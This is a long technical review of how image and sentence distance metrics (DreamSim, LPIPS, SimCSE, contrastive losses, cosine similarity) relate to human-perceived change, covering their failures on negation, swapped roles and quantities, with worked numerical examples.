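Zhang and colleagues found that a function fitted directly to human judgements alone failed to generalise. *PerceptNet* (2019) reports that networks trained on BAPPS did poorly on older datasets with fewer distortions, and that networks trained on those datasets did poorly on BAPPS. Long and colleagues tested LPIPS-type metrics on charts. The metrics matched people's groupings of scatterplots better than a tuned version of SSIM did, but struggled to match people's judgements of colour and shape similarity. A threshold set on one kind of image may therefore be wrong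 for another.

### DreamSim and whole scenes

Whole photographs can differ in pose, layout or the number of objects, which small patches don't show well. Stephanie Fu and colleagues published DreamSim, a metric for these differences, in 2023. Its training data, NIGHTS, consists of synthetic images that vary along many dimensions. As in BAPPS, people saw a reference image and two alternatives, and chose the alternative closer to the reference.

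DreamSim joins the embeddings from several pretrained vision models into one long vector, and its distance is 1 − cosine. Models trained in different ways respond to different aspects of an image, so together they can cover more of what people notice. Fu and colleagues then adjusted the models with a hinge loss, which for one triplet is

L = max(0, m − (d_far − d_near)),

where d_near is the distance from the reference to the image people chose, d_far is the distance to the other image, and m is a margin. Suppose m is 0.05. If the two distances are 0.30 and 0.32, the order is right but the gap is too small, and the loss is 0.03. If they are 0.30 and 0.35, the loss is zero. It is also zero if they are 0.30 and 0.90. Once the order is right by the margin, this loss gives no reason to prefer a small gap to a large one, even if people consider the second image three times as different as the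 first.

### Odd-one-out judgements

Vision models often place closely related things, such as breeds of dog, roughly as people do, but they do worse on broad relations. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2025) reports that one standard model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar. The paper uses human judgements to reorganise the latent space of such models.

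The judgements come from an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most. This implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Some of the same researchers had shown in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) that a linear transformation of a model's embeddings, trained on these answers, increases agreement with people on new images too. But human answers are expensive to collect, and the existing dataset, THINGS, was small compared with what a large model needs.

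Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore trained one model, the teacher, to imitate people's answers, and used it to label images for the other models. The teacher is a large vision model with a linear transformation fitted to the THINGS answers, including how uncertain people were. It predicted 61.7% of held-out answers correctly. Guessing would get 33.3%, and no model could exceed 66.7% because people disagree with each other. The team then used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters and drew triplets from those clusters, usually with two images more closely related to each other than to the third.

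For each triplet, the teacher supplied a probability for each of the three possible answers. Suppose these are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the model in training (the student) gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The training loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The loss in this example is about 0.20, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A student that chose the right image but gave it much too high a probability would still have a loss.

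To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out answers for three kinds of triplet. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a model agreed with the majority of people.

| Triplets | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Images from within one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
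| Two images from one category and one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The largest gains came from the broad comparisons. Some models match the majority answer more often than people agree with one another, which is possible because a majority answer averages out individual differences.

The retrained models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad comparisons, the correlation between model uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. This suggests that the gaps between a model's distances, as well as the order of those distances, carry some information about how close a decision is. A correlation of 0.5 is far from showing that the gaps are the right size.

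With a single labelled example per class, the retrained models also classified images more accurately in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These photographs are unaltered, so the gain doesn't show that the models would resist manipulated inputs.

### Generative or discriminative training

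A network's initial training also affects its distances. Discriminative training teaches it to predict an image's label, which encourages features that separate categories. Generative training teaches it how likely different images are to occur, which encourages features that describe overall structure. Researchers had disagreed about which kind of training gives more human-like results, partly because the networks they compared also differed in design, size and training data.

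In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) removed those differences by training one kind of network with varying mixtures of the two aims. The network gives a score f_y to every label y for an image. The probability of a label is its exp(f_y) divided by the sum of exp(f_y) over all labels, and the probability of the image is proportional to that sum. With two labels and scores of 2 and 0, the first label has a probability of 0.88. Adding 3 to both scores leaves that probability unchanged but makes the image about 20 times as probable. Training on labels alone therefore doesn't determine the sum, which generative training adjusts.

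A setting α controlled the mixture, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). The best network on each of the six tests of agreement with people was a mixture, with α between about 0.3 and 0.8. On BAPPS, the best network had α = 0.6. It had the highest forced-choice score of all the models compared, but its 57.5% on the same-or-different test was below the best discriminative model's 58.4%. The purely discriminative network beat the purely generative one at judging how glossy a surface looks, and an even mixture beat both. An earlier study had found a generative model better at this task, but it had compared networks of different designs.

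Several of the six tests require a network to name objects, which a purely generative network hasn't learned to do, so its poor results on those tests are weak evidence about its distances. BAPPS is a more relevant test for an embedding, and the mixture's advantage there was inconsistent. The best α also varied from test to test, so the study doesn't establish a single setting that produces a human-like distance.

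### From "which is closer" to "by how much"

In all these datasets, people say which image is closer or which is the odd one out, but never by how much. Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, needed a metric for the size of a perceived change. They were building an image-editing slider that would gradually turn a photograph into, say, a winter scene, with equal movements of the slider producing equal perceived changes. Before relying on DreamSim for this, they tested whether its distances grow in proportion to the change people perceive.

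The researchers made 15 scenes, each with one edit at four strengths from subtle to very strong. Fifteen observers saw the original with two of the edited versions and chose the version that had changed more. The researchers turned the 538 judgements into a Bradley-Terry scale for each scene. They compared these scales with the distances each metric measured between the original and the edited versions, using both a rank correlation, which depends only on order, and a linear (Pearson) correlation.

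| Metric | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.862 | 0.855 |
| TPIPS, which also takes a text prompt | 0.859 | 0.856 |
| CLIP, a general image and text model | 0.808 | 0.802 |

Pixel differences had a linear correlation of 0.740 with perceived change, and differences between colour histograms had one of 0.513. For every metric, the linear and rank correlations were within 0.01 of each other. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues conclude that metrics which rank edits correctly also scale nearly linearly with perceived change.

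The study shows that DreamSim measures the strength of an edit better than pixel differences do. It gives much weaker evidence that DreamSim's distances are proportional to perceived change, because four strengths are too few to show much about the shape of a curve. Suppose people perceive the four changes as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric returns their square roots (1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2). The rank correlation is 1 and the linear correlation is 0.995, so these are also within 0.01 of each other, even though the metric makes a fourfold change look twofold. At correlations of around 0.86, the scatter in the data would easily hide this much curvature.

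Linear correlation doesn't depend on where the line starts, so distances of 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34 would also correlate perfectly with perceived changes of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The Bradley-Terry scale can't correct this because it has no true zero. Each scene also has its own scale, so we can't tell from the study whether a distance of 0.3 in one scene looks as large as 0.3 in another. A filter that applies one threshold to a whole collection needs equal distances to look equally large in every scene.

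The small number of judgements is another limit. Four strengths make six pairs per scene, or 90 in all, so each pair received about six judgements. With so few, a vote can easily be unanimous, which shows that the gap is large but not how large. This is most likely when a subtle edit is compared with a very strong one, and those comparisons should show whether large changes are in proportion to small ones. A stronger test would use more strengths per scene and difference scaling, with the untouched photograph as one of the items.

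### Distances that must add up

UniSlider's training loss depends on a second assumption about distance. Let D be the whole distance from the original to the finished edit, and let the slider stand at s, between 0 and 1. The loss is

L = (distance to the original − s × D)² + (distance to the finished edit − (1 − s) × D)².

If D is 0.5 and s is 0.4, the image should lie 0.2 from the original and 0.3 from the finished edit. The loss reaches zero only if both distances equal their targets, which always add up to D. Perceived differences between colours apparently don't add up like this. If each half of a path looks like a change of 1 and the whole looks like a change of 1.6, the halfway image has a target distance of 0.8 from each end but a perceived distance of 1, so the loss can't reach zero along that path.

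DreamSim departs from additivity in the other direction, because it uses 1 − cosine. For an image midway between two perpendicular embeddings, the loss sets a target distance of 0.5 from each end, but the midpoint of the direct route is only 0.29 from each. An image can reach 0.5 only by leaving that route, which means it differs from both the original and the finished edit in some respect. The same happens at smaller angles, so an image can match the target distances and still contain a change that nobody asked for.

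After training, a further step repositions the slider's settings so that the distance from the original image grows evenly. This step doesn't need distances to add up, but the steps between neighbouring images can still be uneven. Across 300 test edits of 11 frames each, the standard deviation of UniSlider's step sizes, measured with DreamSim, was on average 65% of their mean. For six competing sliders it was between 68% and 138%.

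When 25 observers judged which slider spread the change more evenly, they still preferred UniSlider's about 83% of the time, a rate estimated from 881 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. This is useful indirect evidence for DreamSim, since a badly distorted metric should have produced visibly uneven sliders. But the other sliders had long stretches with no visible change followed by sudden jumps, so observers could have preferred UniSlider's even if DreamSim's distances were not proportional to perceived change.

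Serrano-Lozano and colleagues also describe a failure in an edit meant to inflate a deflated ball. By DreamSim's measure, an early frame had made the expected progress because a white patch on the ball had turned red, though the ball was still flat. DreamSim had measured a real change in appearance, but not the change they had requested.

### Getting more information from each answer

Forced choices contain more information than the winner. Five votes to none suggest a clearer difference than three to two, but a simple agreement score treats both as a majority for the same image. Hepburn and colleagues use the vote counts. They suppose that the probability P of choosing one altered image depends only on the two distances:

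P = f(d₀, d₁).

For a given metric, they plot every triplet at the point (d₀, d₁), estimate P there from the votes at nearby points, and then calculate the probability of the actual votes. The chance that all five people choose that image is 0.8⁵ = 0.33 if P is 0.8, but 0.03 if P is 0.5. A metric does well if P is near 1 when everyone chose that image and near 0.5 when the votes were split.

On BAPPS, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual vote counts was about 0.23 with LPIPS and 0.15 with pixel distances. With PIM, which had matched LPIPS on simple agreement, it was slightly lower than with LPIPS, at 0.22.

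This method evaluates metrics and doesn't measure how large a change looks. Before fitting, Hepburn and colleagues transform each metric's distances to spread evenly between 0 and 1, which preserves their order but not their ratios. To estimate the sizes of perceived changes from the votes, a researcher would have to restrict f, for instance by assuming that P depends only on the difference between two perceived changes and that the noise is constant. The estimated sizes would then depend on those assumptions, as they do in difference scaling.

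Xu, McRae and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning*, ask people for a quantity instead. A person sees a reference image, such as an apple, and moves a slider that gradually turns it into a pear, stopping when the picture no longer looks similar to the reference. The slider's position gives a number, but the person only has to compare images, not decide what a rating of "7 out of 10" means.

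In the underlying model, the slider moves an item from its starting point in a latent space along a direction a. If the person stops after γ steps, then

y = γ² aᵀΣa,

where y is the squared perceived distance at which things stop looking similar and Σ is an unknown matrix that determines how much each direction matters. Suppose y is 1, and the person stops after 2 steps in one direction and 4 in another. A single step then has a squared length of 1/4 in the first direction and 1/16 in the second, so its length is 1/2 or 1/4. One step in the first direction counts for twice as much perceived change. With enough directions, a researcher can estimate the whole matrix.

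Xu and colleagues simulated this with 50 dimensions, of which combinations of only 10 mattered. About 600 slider answers gave the same accuracy as at least 1,000 comparisons or rankings. The simulated answers contained no errors, so the reduction could be smaller with real observers.

The model also assumes that Σ is the same everywhere, so the stopping point depends on the direction but not on the reference image. MacAdam's ellipses show that this fails for coordinates on a colour chart, and it may fail in a network's latent space too. The formula also assumes that going twice as far in one direction looks like twice the change, much as Fechner assumed that just-noticeable differences add up. The answers can't be used to test this because they all mark the same perceived distance, the point where similarity ends. They can only show how much one direction matters relative to another.

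## Learning a distance between sentences

Researchers train sentence embeddings on pairs of sentences, because a sentence changes by whole words and a slider can't turn it smoothly into another. People have rated the similarity of some pairs, but for most, the training data record only that the two texts belong together, as a question and its answer do.

### From word vectors to a sentence vector

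A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. Pooling combines these vectors into one, usually by averaging. For example, the token vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) give the sentence vector (1, 1). If each word always had the same vector, "the doctor warned the patient" and "the patient warned the doctor" would have identical averages. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, a token's vector also depends on its position and the tokens around it. The two averages can therefore differ, by an amount that depends on the training.

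Averaging the token vectors of a language model that wasn't trained on similarity gives sentence embeddings that match human ratings poorly. Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych addressed this in 2019 with Sentence-BERT. They ran each sentence of a pair separately through the same network (BERT, which Google had released in 2018), averaged its token vectors, and trained the network to make the two averages reflect human labels for the pair. This also made searches faster. BERT normally processes two sentences together to compare them, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs of the network and 65 hours. Computing one embedding per sentence and comparing the embeddings reduced this to about five seconds.

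In 2021 Tianyu Gao, Xingcheng Yao and Danqi Chen showed with SimCSE that this training can work without human labels. They passed each sentence through the network twice, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time, which produced two slightly different embeddings. Training moved these two closer together and away from the embeddings of other sentences. A second version used sentences written by people. Those written to follow from a given sentence served as matches, and those written to contradict it served as hard negatives, which are wrong answers that resemble the right one.

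Recent models keep this method but start from larger networks and choose their training pairs more carefully. Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models (2025), for example, start from language models with up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 110 million in the smaller version of BERT. They represent a text by the vector of a marker at its end instead of averaging vectors across the text, and users can add an instruction that specifies the kind of match they want. A language model wrote much of the training data.

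Developers now use other models to find hard negatives. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models for searching images of document pages, gives a typical procedure. An existing embedding model finds the pages most similar to a query, and the developers keep only those whose similarity is below 95% of the correct page's, because pages above that limit may be unlabelled correct answers. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents prepare training data, the agents can also have a language model check whether each candidate is a wrong answer.

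A similarity limit could remove negatives that a sentence model needs. In Cao's polar bear example, one model scored the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. The limit would be 0.78, so it would exclude the negation from the training data as a suspected correct answer. A language model that checks candidates could keep the negation, provided that the model handles negation correctly.

### The contrastive loss

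SimCSE and most later models train with a contrastive loss. For a sentence with one match and several negatives, it is

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity to the match, each s⁻ is the similarity to a negative, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match.

Suppose the aspirin instruction has a similarity of 0.8 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a hard negative, and τ is 0.05. Dividing by τ gives 16 and 14. The probability of the paraphrase is e¹⁶/(e¹⁶ + e¹⁴) = 0.88, and the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the negative's similarity falls to 0.5, the gap between the two similarities grows from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability rises to 0.998 and the loss falls to about 0.002. Widening the gap slightly from there lowers the loss about a fiftieth as much as the same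 change would at a gap of 0.1.

As with DreamSim's hinge loss, training does little to move the two sentences further apart once they are in the right order by a clear margin, even if people consider the reversal a much larger change. The loss also depends only on differences between similarities, so similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 give the same loss as 0.8 and 0.7, although the distances (1 − cosine) are 0.7 and 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 and 0.3 in the second.

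In practice each sentence has hundreds or thousands of negatives, so training keeps widening the gap for longer. With 1,000 negatives, all at a gap of 0.3, the loss is 1.25, and it doesn't fall to 0.002 until the gap reaches about 0.65. That gap depends on the temperature and the number of negatives, not on how different the sentences seem to people. A contrastive loss rewards rank agreement but not proportional agreement.

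*Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music* (2026) reports that when captions of music recordings were negated, a baseline model still ranked the matching recording in its top ten results almost as often as with the original captions. The paper attributes this to contrastive training, which focuses on matching correct pairs and does not account for how dissimilar a negated caption is. Adding a loss term that separates each caption from its negated version had a stronger effect than adding negated words to the training captions, and results on the original captions stayed about the same.

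### Training on graded scores

If people have rated the pairs, training can aim for particular values. One version of Sentence-BERT used the loss

L = (cosine − r/5)²,

where r is a human rating from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (the same meaning). Pairs rated 4 and 2 then have target cosines of 0.8 and 0.4. If the model gives 0.9 and 0.7, the order is right, but the losses are 0.01 and 0.09, and training continues to correct both.

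At the targets, the distances 1 − cosine are 0.2 and 0.6, a ratio of 3. The ratings' distances from 5, which are 1 and 3, have the same ratio. This loss therefore aims for proportional agreement, assuming that the steps of the rating scale are equal and that 5 means no change. The agreement holds only for 1 − cosine. The Euclidean distances for the same two pairs are 0.63 and 1.10, a ratio of 1.7.

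CoSENT, a loss that Jianlin Su proposed in 2022, uses only the order of the ratings. It adds a penalty whenever the cosine similarity of a lower-rated pair approaches or exceeds that of a higher-rated pair. For the same cosine similarities, the penalty is the same whether the two pairs are rated 5 and 4 or 5 and 0.

| Loss | Information about each pair | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Match or non-match | A larger gap between match and negatives, with rapidly shrinking benefit |
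| CoSENT | A rating, used only for order | The same order as the ratings |
| Regression | A rating, used as a number | A cosine equal to the rescaled rating |

Regression needs rated sentence pairs, which are scarce. The best-known English collection, the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, has 8,628, while developers can collect or generate millions of matching pairs. As Cao argues, the benchmark's ratings also mostly measure topic, so a model that reproduced them exactly could still place an instruction near one that means the opposite.

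### What the standard test measures

The same benchmark is the standard test of sentence embeddings. Researchers compute the cosine for each test pair and compare the cosines with the ratings. The organisers originally used Pearson correlation, but most researchers now report Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's rank by cosine and its rank by rating.

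If five sentence pairs have ratings of 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0, cosines of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91 give a perfect ρ of 1, and so do cosines of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.10. Swapping the first two cosines in either list lowers ρ to 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. SimCSE's average ρ over seven collections of rated pairs, using the smaller BERT, was 0.763 when trained without labels and 0.816 when trained with them. These scores measure only rank agreement, so they can't show whether any distance is the right size.

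Rare errors also barely affect these scores. If a model ranks the benchmark's 1,379 test pairs perfectly, except that it ranks the least similar pair as the most similar, its score falls by 6/(n + 1), or 0.004, where n is the number of pairs. A model could treat a few pairs with opposite meanings as perfect paraphrases and still have an excellent score, so negation needs its own tests.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) built a test from statements and altered versions of them. A pair scored −1 if the second sentence negated the first, 0 if it said there was no evidence for the first, and 1 if it only hedged the first. The test covers the right kind of change, but it also used Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, so scores of −1, 0.9 and 1 would have produced the same result.

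### Negation, swapped roles and changed quantities

NevIR, a test from 2024, uses pairs of search queries that differ by a negation. Each query has its own correct document, and a model passes a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random ranking would pass 25% of pairs. *NSFL* (2026) reports that the embedding model BGE-Large-v1.5 passed 25.6% and E5-base-v2 passed 19.1%.

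The two models were right on 61% and 58% of individual queries. A model that is right on exactly one query of a pair has ranked the same document first for both. The reported figures imply that this happened in about 71% of pairs for BGE and 77% for E5, so the negation usually didn't change which document ranked first. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

Negating the query did change the scores slightly, and *NSFL* describes a way to amplify the change. Suppose the plain query scores 0.80 with the first document and 0.70 with the second, and the negated query scores 0.77 and 0.74. The first document ranks higher both times. Doubling the negated query's scores and subtracting the plain query's gives 0.74 and 0.78, so the second document now ranks higher. The method raised the pass rates to 50.8% and 43.8%, but it needs both versions of the query, and someone has to know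 which one is negated.

Embeddings trained on sound and text have the same weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested two such models and found that a negated query was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase. In the larger model, WAVE-7B, negating a query changed the embedding only 12% as much as replacing the sound it named. Another test swapped the two sounds in a query, for example changing "rain but no thunder" to "thunder but no rain". The average similarity after the swap was 0.70 in the smaller model and 0.90 in WAVE-7B. Replacing a sound gave 0.58 in the smaller model. These embeddings capture which sounds a query mentions better than which of them it excludes.

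Swapping two names in a sentence causes similar errors. PAWS, a dataset from 2019, contains pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained to recognise paraphrases classified fewer than 40% of its pairs correctly, but reached 85% after training on similar pairs. Those models read both sentences together, so the figures don't apply directly to embeddings. But the improvement suggests that much of the problem comes from training data with few examples where swapping names changes the meaning.

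Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used models on synthetic financial sentences and found that they generally struggled with numerical detail, such as whether a market share grew by 2% or 20%.

In the safety check that Frias audited, changed quantities caused more problems than negation. The table shows how often an edit that changed the meaning was farther from the original than a faithful rewrite was. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a score of 0 means the faithful rewrite was always farther.

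| Edit | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The two collections contain only 15 faithful rewrites in total, so the exact values are uncertain, but the first two rows are far below guessing in both collections. Every harmful edit scored at least 0.832, well above the check's threshold of 0.60. A better threshold would hardly have helped, because even when Frias chose it using the test answers, the average of the share of harmful edits caught and the share of faithful rewrites passed was at most 0.58.

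Frias also tried three repairs: switching to one of the two strongest embedding models, correcting for word overlap, and using a model that reads both sentences together to judge whether one implies the other. The last two looked promising on the first collection, scoring 0.750 and 0.831. On the second, which came from a separate writing session, both scored 0.533, and the stronger embedding model scored 0.433. Frias had fitted the word-overlap correction to the separate pairs built for all four combinations of wording and meaning. The correction did clearly better than guessing only on the first collection, because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two collections.

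Errors of this kind can also cause data loss. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a filter that treats documents with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as duplicates. Frias tested the filter with nine embedding set-ups and found that, between 20% and 90% of the time, it dropped a document that contradicted the one it kept.

### Is cosine similarity arbitrary?

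The failures described so far concern what a model has learned. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) object on mathematical grounds to the measure itself. They study recommender systems, which give each user and each item, such as a film, a vector. The dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) predicts how much the user will like the item. Engineers often use the cosine between two items' vectors to measure how similar the items are.

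Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every film by 3 and dividing that of every user by 3 changes the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate this way instead gives −0.8. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, all three sets of vectors fit the data equally well.

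The most extreme case Steck and colleagues derive is a permissible scaling that makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that reasonable choices of scaling produced very different patterns of similarity from the same data.

The argument applies to linear models trained on dot products, with large values penalized only in the product of the user and item vectors. If the penalty applies to the two sets of vectors separately, as is also common, rescaling the vectors changes the penalty, so the cosines are uniquely determined. Steck and colleagues point out that these cosines still needn't be the best measure of similarity. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, because different layers have different penalties, but they did not test any. One remedy they suggest is to train on cosine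 similarity from the start.

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective. If training keeps every item's vector at length 1, stretching a coordinate would change the lengths, so it is not allowed. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions.

Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because stretching one coordinate can offset shrinking another. The vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying each vector's first coordinate by 1.22 and its second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. When many items point in varied directions, no such rescaling keeps every length at 1, so the conclusion should hold in practice.

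The objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to sentence models trained with a contrastive loss on cosines. Bouhsine also claims that these models' scores "reflect genuine semantic relationships", which doesn't follow. Training on cosines removes one source of arbitrary values, but it can't make the values proportional to perceived change. In Frias's audit, a model made for comparing texts still gave the reversals high similarity scores.

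Word frequency can also distort cosines. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared cosines between BERT's word vectors with human judgements. The cosines understated the similarity of frequent words, even after the researchers accounted for words with several meanings. They traced the effect to how often each word appeared in BERT's training data. The same cosine can therefore correspond to different perceived changes for common and rare words. BERT was not trained on similarity, so the size of the effect may differ in sentence models.

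### The embedding gap

Some safety checks treat a whole region around a sentence's embedding as having the same meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study a filter that must recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A small network classifies the embedding of each question. A verification program can prove that the network gives the same answer at every point in a region, which testing cannot do because the region contains infinitely many points.

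The proof, however, covers points in the embedding space rather than the sentences users type. Most points in a region aren't the embedding of any sentence, and there is no reliable way to recover the sentences a region contains. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. A region may contain a sentence with a different meaning, and it may miss paraphrases of the sentence at its centre. When the researchers asked Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one answer was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the embedding of that answer falls inside the region around the original sentence, the network provably misclassifies it as a question about whether the chatbot is human.

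Each error has its own measure. Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. The other measure, called generalisability, is the share of correct variants, such as misspellings and rephrasings, that fall inside verified regions. A large region holds more paraphrases but is harder to verify than a tiny ball around one embedding, which contains almost no other sentences.

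To reduce the gap, Casadio and colleagues fit each region to real variants of a sentence. They first discard variants whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.6 or less, then draw a box around the embeddings of the rest, rotated to fit closely. If two variants lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), an upright box around them covers the whole unit square, including corners far from both, while a box turned by 45° can be a thin strip between them. They then train the network on the points in each box that it is most likely to misclassify.

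The table gives the results for the smallest of the three embedding models, on questions about the chatbot's identity and on medical questions. The rows for ordinary training also use the filtered boxes.

| Questions | Method | Regions verified | Variants inside verified regions | Embedding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ordinary training | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| Identity | Training on the boxes | 15.9% | 19.0% | 0.03% |
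| Identity | Training on the boxes, with filter | 21.9% | 21.7% | 0.09% |
| Medical | Ordinary training | 58.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Medical | Training on the boxes | 70.6% | 70.1% | 0% |
| Medical | Training on the boxes, with filter | 73.5% | 70.6% | 0% |

Training on the boxes made the largest difference, but more than three quarters of the identity variants remained outside the verified regions. The choice of embedding also mattered. With an embedding model about 60 times larger, only 11% of the identity regions and 20% of the medical ones were verified after training on the boxes and filtering.

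The embedding error of 0.09% is 3 regions out of 3,400, but the count appears to include errors only in verified regions, of which there were about 744. Measured against those, the rate is 0.4%. The medical test was also easier than it could have been. Its wrong-class sentences were non-medical questions, so the regions only had to exclude a different topic. Excluding a medical question with one word changed to its opposite would have been harder.

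The share of variants inside the regions may also be inflated. In the medical test, it closely follows the share of verified regions, and the variant counts match the numbers generated from the 989 sentences at the regions' centres. The test therefore seems to count mostly the variants that determined the boxes' shape, so it provides little evidence about other paraphrases.

The variants were not always valid. Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's rephrasings of the identity questions and judged that 78% and 70% kept the correct label, though they often disagreed about which ones. The cosine filter kept a similar share, 67%, but nobody checked whether it removed the right ones. The filter uses the same embedding whose errors it is meant to reduce, so if that embedding places a genuine paraphrase far from the original, the filter leaves it out when the box is drawn.

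## How context alters what counts as a large change

Whether an edit counts as a large change depends on what the reader needs to know. A typist copying the delivery note "To 15 Mill Road: morphine, 15 mg per dose" could mistype either 15 as 75. If the error is in the address, the courier goes to the wrong house, but the pharmacist prepares the same medicine. If it is in the dose, the patient could die, but the courier's route stays the same.

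A conditional distance, written d(x, y | c), takes the context c as a third input. The goal for an embedding then becomes

d(x, y | c) = k × h(x, y | c),

where h is the change people perceive when they judge with c in mind. No single fixed distance can meet this goal for the delivery note. It must make one edit larger than the other, or make them equal, so it will disagree with the courier or the pharmacist even about the order.

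One way to build a conditional distance is to keep the embedding and change how much each coordinate counts:

d(x, y | c)² = Σᵢ wᵢ(c) (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Suppose one coordinate represents the address and another the dose, and each edit moves its coordinate by 1. With weights of 0.01 and 1 for the pharmacist, the address edit has a distance of 0.1 and the dose edit a distance of 1. Swapping the weights gives the courier's distances. But reweighting can't restore information that the embedding has lost, such as the exact digits. The alternative is to give the model the context along with each input, so that the embedding depends on both.

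Even when distances are proportional to perceived change within each context, one threshold works for all contexts only if the constant of proportionality, k, is the same in each. Otherwise, each context needs its own threshold.

### The same word in two sentences

The sentence around a word is a context too. Linguists who study how words change meaning have long compared a word's uses, but assigning each use to a dictionary sense is hard when the senses overlap. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026), a critique of a benchmark for detecting such changes, describes an influential alternative called DURel (Diachronic Usage Relatedness). In DURel, which Schlechtweg and colleagues introduced in 2018, annotators see two uses of a word and judge how related they are. *The DURel Annotation Tool* (2023) gives an example for the word "arm", in which one sentence describes a woman opening a vein in her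 arm and the other describes a man seeing someone within reach of his arm.

The scale runs from 1 for unrelated meanings to 4 for identical ones. *A Wind of Change* (2019) describes a collection of 60 such pairs for each of 22 German words, or 1,320 in total. Some pairs come from a single period, either 1750–1799 or 1850–1899, and others combine a use from each. The five annotators' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.66. Researchers then rank the words by the mean relatedness of the pairs that span both periods. A lower mean suggests a greater change.

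A language model can supply a similar measure without annotators. It computes a contextual embedding of the word in every sentence, and researchers average the distances between earlier and later uses:

D = (1/(n₁n₂)) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(uᵢ, vⱼ),

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the n₁ earlier embeddings and v₁, v₂ and so on are the n₂ later ones.

This average can be high for a word that is ambiguous but hasn't changed. Suppose two uses with the same sense are 0.1 apart and two with different senses are 0.7 apart. "Mouse" once meant only the animal, and half of its later uses mean the computer device. "Bank" means a riverside half the time and a financial company half the time in both periods. D is 0.4 for both words, though only "mouse" has changed. The average distance within each period distinguishes them. It is 0.4 in both periods for "bank", but rises from 0.1 to 0.4 for "mouse". *Evaluating the Evaluator*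 therefore treats lower relatedness across periods than within them as the evidence of change.

Averaging distances also requires more than rank agreement. If every pair of uses of one word has a distance of 0.4, and another word's distances are 0.1 for half of its pairs and 0.6 for the rest, the averages are 0.40 and 0.35, so the first word seems to have changed more. Squaring all the distances keeps the pairs in the same order, but the averages become 0.16 and 0.185, and the second word seems to have changed more. Averaging the human ratings has the same weakness, because it assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal.

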